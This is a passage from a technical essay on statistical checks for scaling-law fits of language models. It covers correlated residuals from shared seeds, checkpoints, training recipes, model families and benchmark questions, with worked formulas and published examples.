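Even a properly optimised fit with clean residuals may be only one of many that match the data about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei, whose synthetic example appeared in the first section, also examined four real sweeps, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They fitted each sweep with the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Poor optimisation explains part of these differences, since the standard fits had a total penalty 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. But it can't explain the gap in the synthetic example, where both curves were almost optimal.

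The floor $E$ is often the hardest constant to estimate. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters, but none had a loss close enough to the floor to determine it. They fixed it at 1.55 and reported that using 1.85 instead would mainly have rescaled the exponent for model size. As Zhao warns, an error in the floor can distort the exponents.

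Curves that fit equally well leave similarly small residuals, so no residual check can choose between them. This matters for independence because all forecasts from one curve share its error. If $\hat f$ is the fitted curve and the new runs' own errors are independent of one another and of the fit, the misses of two new runs $i$ and $j$ still have covariance

$$\text{Cov}(\text{miss}_i, \text{miss}_j) = \text{Cov}\big(\hat{f}(x_i), \hat{f}(x_j)\big)$$

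For two runs of similar size this is close to the full variance of the curve's prediction there.

### What the runs in a sweep share

Even with the right formula, the runs share more than a recipe on paper.

| What the runs share | Errors it can tie together |
|---|---|
| Training text | All runs, though the fitted constants absorb most of the effect |
| Order of the text | Runs with the same amount of data, which have read the same passages |
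| Test text | All runs, especially those with similar losses |
| Learning rate and other settings | Runs of similar size, if the settings suit some sizes better than others |
| Random starting values | Runs of the same size (models of different sizes can't start from identical values) |
| One training run | All checkpoints taken from it |

Training settings are a particular danger because their effect usually changes with model size. Li and colleagues found that the best learning rate was 0.004 for their models with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for those with a billion. Using one rate for every model, instead of tuning each, greatly changed the fitted law. Yet the fit with 0.001 everywhere had the smallest total penalty of all the versions they compared, including the tuned one, so badly tuned runs can evidently lie on a very smooth curve. McCourt and colleagues likewise found that better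 tuning methods slightly improved their large models but made the results deviate systematically from the usual scaling laws.

Tuning can also introduce bias. Ajroldi and colleagues tried at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) for each model size and amount of data, and kept the lowest loss. If 15 combinations had the same true loss and independent noise, the lowest measured loss would on average be 1.7 standard deviations below the true loss. The fitted constants absorb this bias if it is the same for all model sizes and amounts of data. If a team tries fewer combinations for its large models, the bias shrinks with size and makes the fitted curve too shallow.

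In a training run, one random seed determines the model's starting values and another determines the order of the text. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares training losses for a model with 124 million parameters. Three runs that shared both seeds and were matched on effective learning rate differed in loss by only 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Changing either seed produced substantially larger differences. Runs of the same size that share both seeds therefore share part of their error.

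*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the text changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But it fits earlier findings, cited in the paper, that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs. If so, two models of different sizes that read the same text in the same order should share little of their random variation in loss, because their starting values differ anyway. That would reduce the concern about correlated residuals in sweeps such as Ajroldi and colleagues', in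 which all runs normally used the same text order and seed.

### Checkpoints from one run

Checkpoints are the clearest case of dependence within a sweep, but they are tempting to use because one run can supply dozens. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends fitting to intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models, after finding that full training curves predict losses well. *Universal scaling law* (2026) argues that losses at any fixed fraction of training follow a law with the same compute exponent, so all checkpoints can help to estimate that exponent. Li and colleagues found that checkpoints sometimes made the fit more stable, but not reliably.

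Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how strongly checkpoint errors are correlated, in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. In their main experiments, they trained models with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games, and estimated how much the loss varied between random seeds. They took the part of each run's loss above the floor, divided it by its value at the end of that run, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all model sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the normalised curves of different models agreed more closely than the unnormalised curves of one model trained with different seeds. This held for up to the last half of training.

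Such close agreement is possible only if a run's luck persists. Let $\psi(t)$ be the relative error at time $t$ and $\psi(T)$ the one at the end. Dividing by the final loss leaves approximately $\psi(t) - \psi(T)$. If both errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $r$, then

$$\text{Var}[\psi(t) - \psi(T)] = 2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $r$ exceeds 0.5. If every pair among ten late checkpoints had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would provide as much information as 1.8 independent runs, and adding more checkpoints from that run could not raise this figure above two.

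Checkpoints can still improve predictions, because they show the shape of the loss curve in detail. But averaging over them doesn't remove the random variation that all checkpoints in a run share, so an interval calculated as if each checkpoint were a separate run will be too narrow.

Some finished models also share part of their training. To save compute, Ajroldi and colleagues trained each model on up to 300 billion tokens and branched off shorter versions at eight earlier points, lowering the learning rate over the last fifth of each version's training. The 200-billion-token and 300-billion-token versions with the same settings therefore share their first 160 billion tokens of training.

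### The checks, in order

The first step is to plot the residuals against model size, amount of data and fitted loss. Using the fitted loss avoids the sorting problem in the vision-language study. The plot against amount of data should be separate for each model size, because a combined plot can hide an interaction. In Ajroldi and colleagues' sweep, for example, the rising residuals of small models and the falling residuals of large models would partly cancel. The patterns to look for are bends, slopes and changes in spread. The plots should also mark checkpoints or branches of the same run.

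Next, put the residuals in order of size or data and count the streaks of equal sign. (Statisticians call these streaks runs, which is confusing here.) With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative residuals, $n$ in total, independent errors give an expected number of streaks of

$$1 + \frac{2n_+n_-}{n}$$

With ten positive and ten negative residuals, the expected number of same-sign streaks is 11, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Five or fewer streaks would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, so they would be good evidence of a misfit or a shared error. Fitting makes residuals alternate slightly more than the true errors do, so the count tends to understate the problem. The test ignores the size of the residuals and has little power with fewer than about ten points.

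The third check is to repeat some runs with new seeds for both the starting values and the order of the text. With $r$ repeats at each of $m$ settings and $p$ fitted constants, compare the noise variance estimated from the gaps between the averages and the curve with the one estimated from the spread between repeats:

$$F = \frac{r\sum_j (\bar{y}_j - \hat{f}_j)^2 / (m - p)}{\sum_j \sum_k (y_{jk} - \bar{y}_j)^2 / \big(m(r-1)\big)}$$

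Here $y_{jk}$ is the loss of repeat $k$ at setting $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average at that setting, and $\hat{f}_j$ is the fitted value. The ratio should be near 1 if the formula is right and the errors are independent with equal variance. With two repeats and a misfit as large as the noise, the ratio should be about 3. If the noise shrinks with size, as in Farseer, the calculation should weight the settings accordingly.

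Two repeats per setting are enough if there are many settings. McCourt and colleagues trained every combination of size, training length and simulated hardware fault rate with two seeds, which gives 52 pairs of runs at each fault rate. But repeats can't reveal errors caused by the training recipe they share.

Seed noise isn't always small or normally distributed. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports very little variation between five runs of a model with 111 million parameters, except when the learning rate was constant and at its highest setting. In that case the loss sometimes spiked, and some runs never fully recovered. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that when meaningless tokens were mixed into the training text, two of four runs that differed only in their seed diverged (their loss jumped and stayed high). On clean text, none of the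 20 runs with different seeds diverged. Larger models were more sensitive to the added noise, so the spread between seeds can grow with model size as well as shrink.

For the largest runs, which are usually too expensive to repeat, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. This captures short-term fluctuations but not any error that all those checkpoints share, so it may understate the noise between runs.

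A final check is to refit the curve without the largest models and test its predictions on them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) does this with four size limits. When the fit included models of up to 30 million parameters, the typical error was about 5 percent on the fitted runs and 8 percent on the larger ones. When the limit was 60 million, both errors were about 5 percent. Raising the limit from 100 million to 190 million moved the exponent $\beta$ from 0.35 to 0.49 but hardly changed the error on larger models, so a successful forecast doesn't confirm the individual constants.

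The Farseer team tested its law on a model with 25.1 billion parameters, far larger than any in the fit, and the prediction was off by 0.47 percent. Over six such tests, the law's average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the Chinchilla formula. The law gives the 25.1-billion-parameter model a loss of at least 0.27 bits per character, so the error was at least 0.0013 bits per character, over three times the noise amplitude of the largest fitted models. Most of that error probably came from the fitted curve rather than noise, in which case the law would miss another run of the same size by a similar amount in the same direction.

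Held-out runs should cover several model sizes. Ajroldi and colleagues tested their formulas on many amounts of data but only one larger model size, so an error specific to that size would affect every test point.

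## Checking residuals across models that share data, architecture or developer

An analyst who fits a curve to published models, rather than running a controlled sweep, has to use whatever developers released. The training recipes are often undisclosed, and many of the models are derived from one another. *AI Cartography* examines over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested openly available models on the same benchmarks. Many entries are modified versions of a few base models. They include fine-tunes, which are trained further on extra data; merges, which combine the parameters of several models; and quantizations, which store the parameters at lower precision. Treating all these entries as independent makes a fit look more precise than it is and pulls it towards the base models with the most descendants.

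### How models come to share errors

A fine-tune inherits most of its base model's strengths and weaknesses. If the base model lies above the curve, its fine-tunes probably will too, except on skills that the extra training changed. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared the Yi-1.5 models with the chat versions made from them. The chat versions were clearly better at following instructions, but the estimated differences in mathematics, common sense and logical reasoning were small. A model merged from two families can inherit errors from both.

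Models from unrelated developers can share errors because they share training text. Much of this text comes from the public web, and many teams use the same ready-made collections. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, an academic paper, trains its models on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational text, and splits the text into tokens with the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 2. If such a collection contains little code, every model trained on it will tend to be worse at programming than its size suggests.

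Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can also produce correlated residuals. The new model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, so it may lie well above a curve based on its own training compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that Microsoft's Phi models were a clear outlier in compute efficiency. They think this is probably because the compute figures leave out the compute used to generate Phi's training data. If several developers used the same teacher, their models could all lie above the curve and share the teacher's weaknesses.

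Developers also copy one another's training recipes. A popular learning rate that suits small models but not large ones would worsen the performance of the large models of everyone who adopted it, which would tilt the fitted curve instead of shifting it.

Test questions can also leak into the training text. A leak into one developer's data raises the scores of that developer's model family on one benchmark. A leak into a widely used training dataset raises the scores of many families, but only for models trained after the leak, so the increase can look like progress over time. Ruan and colleagues say their method doesn't account for such contamination.

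### Architecture can shift the curve

*Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images* suggests that loss falls at a similar rate across architectures as data increases, but differs in level. Walmsley, Bowles and colleagues (2024) trained 32 networks from five architecture families on about 120,000 to 490,000 volunteer-labelled images, training each network at least three times at each dataset size. In every family, loss fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, with slopes between −0.84 and −0.95 per tenfold increase.

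Comparing the fitted lines at about 246,000 images, in the middle of the range, is more informative than comparing the published intercepts, which run from 23.9 to 24.8 but describe the loss at a single image, far outside the data. At 246,000 images, the fitted losses run from 19.38 for ConvNeXT, the best family, to 19.72 for ResNet, the oldest. This gap of 0.34 is over six times the standard deviation of the random error, which Walmsley and colleagues estimated at 0.052, assuming the error was normal with constant variance. A single line fitted to all five families would leave residuals with a within-family correlation of roughly 0.9.

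The evidence for a common slope is weaker because the amount of data varied only fourfold. The slopes of MaxViT (−0.94) and ConvNeXT (−0.84) differ by about 2.4 standard errors. With ten pairs to compare, one gap of that size is not very surprising, but the true slopes may still differ.

Some of the difference in level may come from the training recipe. MaxViT and ConvNeXT were unstable at the learning rate used for the other families, so Walmsley and colleagues lowered it and randomly skipped layers during training. They say this may have given the two families a small advantage, and their lines are the two lowest. Even an analyst who gave each family its own level would be wrong to treat those two levels as independent, because both families were trained with the same changes.

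### One law can sometimes cover several architectures

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* fits a joint scaling law to an ordinary language model and three looped ones, which pass the text through a shared block of layers two, four or eight times. The looped models do about as much computation per token as the ordinary one but have fewer parameters. When each architecture uses its best model size for a given compute budget, the looped models' losses are 0.03 to 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's. A single curve that ignored looping would leave these gaps in the residuals.

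The team avoided this by replacing the number of parameters in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with

$$N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters used once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the repeated block, and $r$ is the number of passes. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much each repetition is worth. If it were 1, repeating the block would be as good as adding new layers, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The estimate was 0.46. With this one extra constant, the mean residual of every architecture was within 0.006 of zero, compared with a typical residual of 0.010.

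So differences in architecture need not produce correlated residuals if the scaling law includes the feature that differs. Including it was possible here because one team varied a known feature and trained every model on the same text. But published models differ in many features at once, and developers don't report all of them.

Even in this study, the problem returned when the team changed the training method. To save compute, they sent the learning signal directly through only the later half of the passes. The refitted law then systematically underestimated the loss of the two-pass model, in which only one pass received a direct signal.

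### Laws with family effects

Ruan and colleagues' approach, which they call observational scaling, allows each family to have its own level and slope. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families and summarised each model's scores in three numbers, which captured about 97 percent of the variation. If $S_m$ stands for these capabilities of model $m$ and $C_m$ for its training compute, then within family $f$

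$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The slope $\theta_f$ and level $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently the family turns compute into capability. A second equation relates capability to the error rate $E_m$ on some harder task:

$$\log\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

This equation has no subscript for the family. An efficient family has higher values of $S_m$, so its models lie further along the shared curve instead of off it. This removes one large source of correlated residuals, but not family effects specific to the harder task, such as a leak of that task's questions.

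The drawback is that the second equation needs a model's benchmark scores as input. To forecast a model from its compute alone, the analyst must know the family's level and slope, which nobody knows for a developer's first model.

Ruan and colleagues also say they ignore differences in efficiency within a family. For example, a developer might distil its small models from its largest one, which would lift only the small ones above the family's line. This is hard to check because most families of open models have only three to five sizes, so fitting a line with two constants leaves one to three degrees of freedom.

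Cai and colleagues instead give all families a common slope and treat the family's level as random. They describe model $i$ in family $l$ by its abilities in four skills:

$$\theta_i^{(l)} = \alpha_l + \beta^{\top} x_i^{(l)}$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ contains the logarithms of model size and training tokens, and the product of the two logarithms. The family effect $\alpha_l$ is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for each skill. Each benchmark score depends on a mixture of the four skills plus an error. Cai and colleagues assume that these errors are independent given $\alpha_l$, but the scores are correlated within a family.

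The estimated slopes imply that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, belonging to a family one standard deviation above average in mathematics helps about as much as training on 3.4 times as much text.

The equation has no term for individual models. If one model does better than its siblings on every benchmark, perhaps because its training happened to go well, its errors are correlated across benchmarks, which the assumption rules out. The common slope is also a simplification, and Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work.

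They also define a family narrowly, counting fine-tunes as separate families from their base models because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. That gives 170 families for 285 models, or 1.7 models per family. In their theory, standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of families. If the 170 families consisted of 85 pairs with identical family effects, there would be half as many independent effects, and standard errors that depend mainly on those effects would be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

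### How much variance families share

*AI Cartography* provides the most direct estimates of shared variance. It divides the variance of scores on six benchmarks among four groupings, with and without model size in the analysis: the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, its architecture, and its deployment type (such as base model, chat model or merge).

| Source of variance | Share, ignoring size | Share, including size |
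|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% | 11.3% |

The benchmark's share of the variance is mostly due to some tests being harder than others. The paper emphasises that contributors account for more variance than architecture and deployment type together. This difference is clear when the analysis ignores size but nearly disappears when it includes size.

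The second column of shares applies to residuals around a scaling law and allows a rough estimate of the within-family correlation. Fitting a separate curve to each benchmark removes the benchmark's share, which leaves 53.9 percent of the variance. If two models tested on the same benchmark share only a contributor, they have 10.5 of those percentage points in common (7.8 for the contributor and 2.7 for the combination of contributor and benchmark), so their correlation is about 0.19. The correlation is also about 0.19 if they share only an architecture. If they share both, it rises to about 0.53, although this figure relies on combinations for which the data are sparse. The value of 0.3 in earlier examples is therefore realistic for related models.

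These correlations are approximate because the shares include differences in slope, whose effect depends on model size. The contributor label is also crude, because it reflects not only who submitted a model but how well they documented it and whether the entry was later removed. Mislabelled models usually make a family effect look smaller than it is.

The slope varies much less across model families for general ability than for individual benchmark scores. The standard deviation mentioned earlier, 94 percent of the average slope, is for raw benchmark scores. The corresponding figure is about 18 percent for the general factor in *AI Cartography*, which is the ability that all six benchmarks have in common. The two analyses differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that family differences in slope are less of a problem for a broad capability score than for a single benchmark.

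Shared effects matter most at the top of the ranking. When the team ranked models by estimated general ability, after adjusting for contributor and deployment type, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent. If someone picks out a model because its score is surprisingly high, shared effects have probably raised that score.

### Estimating the correlation from a table of residuals

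An analyst can estimate the within-family correlation from a list of residuals with family labels. The idea is to compare the variation between family averages with the variation inside families. Suppose there are $n$ models in $G$ families, family $g$ has $n_g$ models, and $e_{ig}$ is the residual of model $i$ in family $g$. Compute

$$\text{MSB} = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{e}_g - \bar{e})^2}{G-1}, \qquad \text{MSW} = \frac{\sum_g \sum_i (e_{ig} - \bar{e}_g)^2}{n-G}$$

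where $\bar{e}_g$ is the family's mean residual and $\bar{e}$ the overall mean. If the errors are independent, both quantities estimate the same variance. A shared shock raises the first one. The estimated correlation is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (n_0 - 1)\,\text{MSW}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the family size if all families are equally large, and $(n - \sum_g n_g^2/n)/(G-1)$ otherwise. A negative estimate usually means that the true correlation is close to zero.

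The looped-model study publishes everything needed for an example:

| Passes through the repeated block | Runs | Mean residual | Typical residual (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | −0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 29 | +0.004 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 29 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 29 | +0.001 | 0.010 |

An average of 29 independent residuals of size 0.010 has a standard error of about 0.002, so a mean of −0.006 is about three standard errors from zero, even though it is smaller than a typical residual. The formulas give an MSB of about $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ and an MSW of about $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$, which imply a correlation of about 0.13. If the errors were independent, a ratio of MSB to MSW this large would occur less than 1 time in 200. At this correlation, the 116 runs provide about as much information on the curve's overall level as 25 independent runs.

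The estimate is very uncertain because four architectures provide only four family averages. Even if the shocks and the remaining errors are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 0.72.

A positive estimate also does not show the cause. When the team reran the best model of each architecture with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.001 to 0.003. This seed noise accounts for less than a tenth of the residual variance, so most of the rest probably comes from imperfections in the joint law.

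With published models, it helps to restrict the calculation to families that overlap in size. If one developer made only small models and another only large ones, a curve of the wrong shape would give the two different average residuals, which would look like a family effect. A family that is alone at one end of the range can also pull the curve towards itself and hide its shock. The analyst can shuffle the family labels many times among models of similar size and recalculate $\hat{\rho}$ each time. If the original estimate exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

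### Leaving out a whole family

A more demanding test is to remove one family, fit the law to the others, and predict every model in the removed family. The analyst then repeats this for each family and records the average error and the spread of errors around it.

Suppose a family of five models is left out of the fit and the curve is well estimated. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the family's average error has a standard deviation of $0.45\sigma$. With a within-family correlation of 0.5, this rises to $0.77\sigma$. If the average errors of left-out families are typically much larger than $0.45\sigma$, the models within families share errors, or the law omits a feature that distinguishes the families.

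Leaving out one model at a time is an easier test than leaving out a whole family, particularly for a law that gives each family its own level, because most of the family's shock can be estimated from the models that stay in the fit. In the same example, the prediction error for one withheld model has a standard deviation of about $0.79\sigma$, compared with at least $\sigma$ for a model from a new family.

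The published tests mostly measure how well scaling laws predict new models from families already in the fit, which is easier than predicting models from a new developer. Ruan and colleagues fitted their law to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then predicted 30 larger ones. Capability scores gave much better predictions than training compute did, but this split puts the smallest Llama 2 model in the fit and larger Llama 2 models in the test. The team later tested its published predictions on 20 newly released models, but these included new versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, earlier versions of which were in the original data. Cai and colleagues' 95 percent prediction intervals contained nearly all the scores of their held-out models, but each of those models had smaller relatives in the fit. These results are encouraging for predicting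 the next, larger model in a known family, but provide less support for forecasts about a new developer.

Refitting without a family of models also shows which conclusions depend on it. In the looped-model study, after the recipe changed, the joint law explained 98.3 percent of the variance in loss. Leaving out the two-pass models raised this to 99.6 percent, but $\varphi$, the estimated value of a repetition, only moved from 0.380 to 0.373. The two-pass models therefore caused most of the poor fit but had little effect on $\varphi$.

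### When dependence crosses family lines

All these methods assume that different families are independent. Cai and colleagues recognise in their test that this assumption can fail. To predict the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, they excluded the base model of the same size and everything derived from it when fitting. Yet the likelihood they maximise still treats Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as independent families.

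Even weak correlations between families can matter a lot, because so many pairs of models are in different families. For example, a dataset might contain 100 models in 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between residuals in the same family. If the families are independent, the 100 models provide as much information about the average as 45 independent models. If residuals in different families have a correlation of 0.05, this falls to 14.

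An analyst may suspect that something shared, such as a base model or teacher, links the residuals of different model families. To check, the analyst can multiply the mean residuals of each pair of families. If the average product is clearly higher for pairs that share the suspected cause than for other pairs, that is evidence of dependence. If the links form separate clusters, merging each cluster into one larger family accounts for them. If they overlap, as when two models share a developer but not a data source, each grouping needs its own effect, as in *AI Cartography*.

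This comparison can't detect a shock common to all families, such as one from web text that nearly every developer uses. It also has little power when the analyst knows of only a few related pairs, or doesn't know which families used the same teacher. In that case, comparing which test questions the models get wrong may reveal a connection that their average scores don't show.

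## Checking benchmark scores when models fail the same questions

Two models with no known connection can still get the same test questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often both picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. The study compared 349 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, and 71 models from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, on 14,042 questions with four options.

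| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average pair | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same wrong option, by chance | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Added if the models share a company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added if they share an architecture | 0.076 | not available |
| Added if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. On HELM, high accuracy mattered much more to agreement than a shared company. Models from different companies could also agree closely. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both failed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An analyst who grouped models by developer would put these two in different families.

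The standard errors of these effects are probably too small. The regression for the Open LLM Leaderboard has 60,726 pairs, but they come from only 349 models, and each model appears in 348 pairs. The architecture effect is about 100 reported standard errors from zero, so it would very likely remain significant after a correction.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. They adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

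### Errors measured against a common reference

Kim and colleagues also correlated residuals directly. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves. Each residual was a model's rating minus the human rating. The residuals of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was 0.02 higher if the models came from the same company, a difference of less than two standard errors.

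Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found even higher correlations between models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out the 27 percent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

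But part of these correlations comes from subtracting the same outcome from every forecast. Suppose half the outcomes are yes, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both errors contain the outcome, which has a variance of 0.25, and each forecaster adds a separate variance of 0.04. The errors then have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though the forecasters share no misconception. Spiro's models did better than random guessing, so the example exaggerates the effect, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't tell us how much the models' mistakes have in common. In the résumé task, a mistake by the human rater likewise enters every model's residual.

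### Picking the same wrong option does not change a score

Which wrong option a model picks can change the result of a majority vote, but it doesn't affect the model's own benchmark score, which counts only right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The vote might have done better if the failing models had spread their answers over all the wrong options, but each model's own score would have been the same.

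For a scaling fit, the relevant question is whether two models fail the same questions more often than their accuracies imply. An older measure called error consistency, which Goel and colleagues extended, captures this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their failures were independent. If both models have accuracy $p$ and their right-or-wrong results have covariance $c$, they are both right with probability $p^2 + c$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p)^2 + c$. The formula then reduces to $c/[p(1-p)]$, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of results. Goel and colleagues count different wrong answers as a disagreement, which is reasonable for studying how models reach their answers but makes their measure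 less suitable for studying scores.

Kim and colleagues don't report this correlation in their main results, but their appendix has enough data to estimate it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average pair of models with different companies and architectures gave the same answer to 39.8 percent of the questions that both failed and 23.8 percent of the questions that at least one failed. If two models give the same answer to a question that one of them fails, both have failed it. The share of questions failed by at least one model that both failed is therefore 0.238 divided by 0.398, or about 60 percent. It would have been about 37 percent if failures were independent. The 60 percent share and the overall agreement rate of 48.3 percent together imply a correlation of about 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.40 for HELM. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture raises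 the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.6. These figures are approximate because they combine averages from separate regressions.

Other data give similar correlations. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) tested six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, the same test that Kim and colleagues used for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Accounting for which question each answer belonged to raised the test statistic for differences between models from 2.90 to 4.45. The question must therefore explain about 35 percent of the variance in results within a model, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.35. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their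 errors were independent.

### How shared questions link two scores

A correlation of 0.4 between results on single questions sounds serious, but its effect on a scaling fit depends on the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Model $A$'s result on question $i$ is

$$s_{A,i} = x_{A,i} + \varepsilon_{A,i}$$

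where $x_{A,i}$ is the model's probability of answering that question correctly and $\varepsilon_{A,i}$ is the luck of a single attempt. The score $\bar{s}_A$ is the average over all $n$ questions. For two models that answer the same questions,

$$\text{Cov}(\bar{s}_A, \bar{s}_B) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\text{Cov}(s_{A,i}, s_{B,j}) = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

The terms that pair two different questions are zero because the questions are drawn independently. That leaves $n$ terms in which both models answer the same question. The randomness in one model's attempt is unrelated to the randomness in the other's, so only the success probabilities contribute. Their covariance is positive if the models tend to have low success probabilities on the same questions.

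The score of a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. If two models each have an accuracy of 0.5 and their results have a correlation of 0.4, their covariance on a single question is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$.

| | 500 questions | 12,032 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation of the part that both scores share | 0.014 | 0.003 |
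| Correlation between the two sampling errors | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Resulting correlation between residuals with a standard deviation of 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

Adding more questions doesn't make the sampling errors less correlated, since their variance and covariance shrink at the same rate. But it makes both errors so small that other causes account for most of the residuals. The last row is for a case where a model's score typically differs from the scaling law's prediction by five percentage points, and every source of error except the choice of questions is independent between models.

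Even the 0.08 overstates the problem, because nearly all pairs of models have correlated failures. If a benchmark happens to contain too many easy questions, most scores rise and the fitted curve rises with them. This leaves mainly the extra correlation between related models in the residuals, about 0.10 to 0.15 by the estimate above. That extra correlation adds only 0.02 to 0.03 to the correlation between their residuals with 500 questions, and about 0.001 with 12,032. *AI Cartography*'s results for the same leaderboard implied a within-family correlation of about 0.19 for models from one contributor, so most of that correlation must have other causes, at least on the leaderboard's largest benchmarks.

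The luck of which questions a benchmark includes does not always cancel completely. If it happens to include more hard questions, strong models' scores fall more than those of weak models, which would have failed most hard questions anyway. Models of similar accuracy therefore share more of this luck than models far apart on the curve, and a small benchmark can slightly bend the curve as well as shift it.

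The number of questions can also overstate how precisely a benchmark measures a model's average score, because many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. Miller compared the usual standard error with one that accounts for these groups, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the test measures the average score about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

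Whether the chance selection of questions counts as an error depends on the forecast. If a forecaster wants to predict the next model's score on the same benchmark, the questions are fixed and their difficulty affects the old and new scores alike, so much of its effect cancels. If the score is meant to represent a general ability, the selection is a source of error, because a new version of the test would give a different result.

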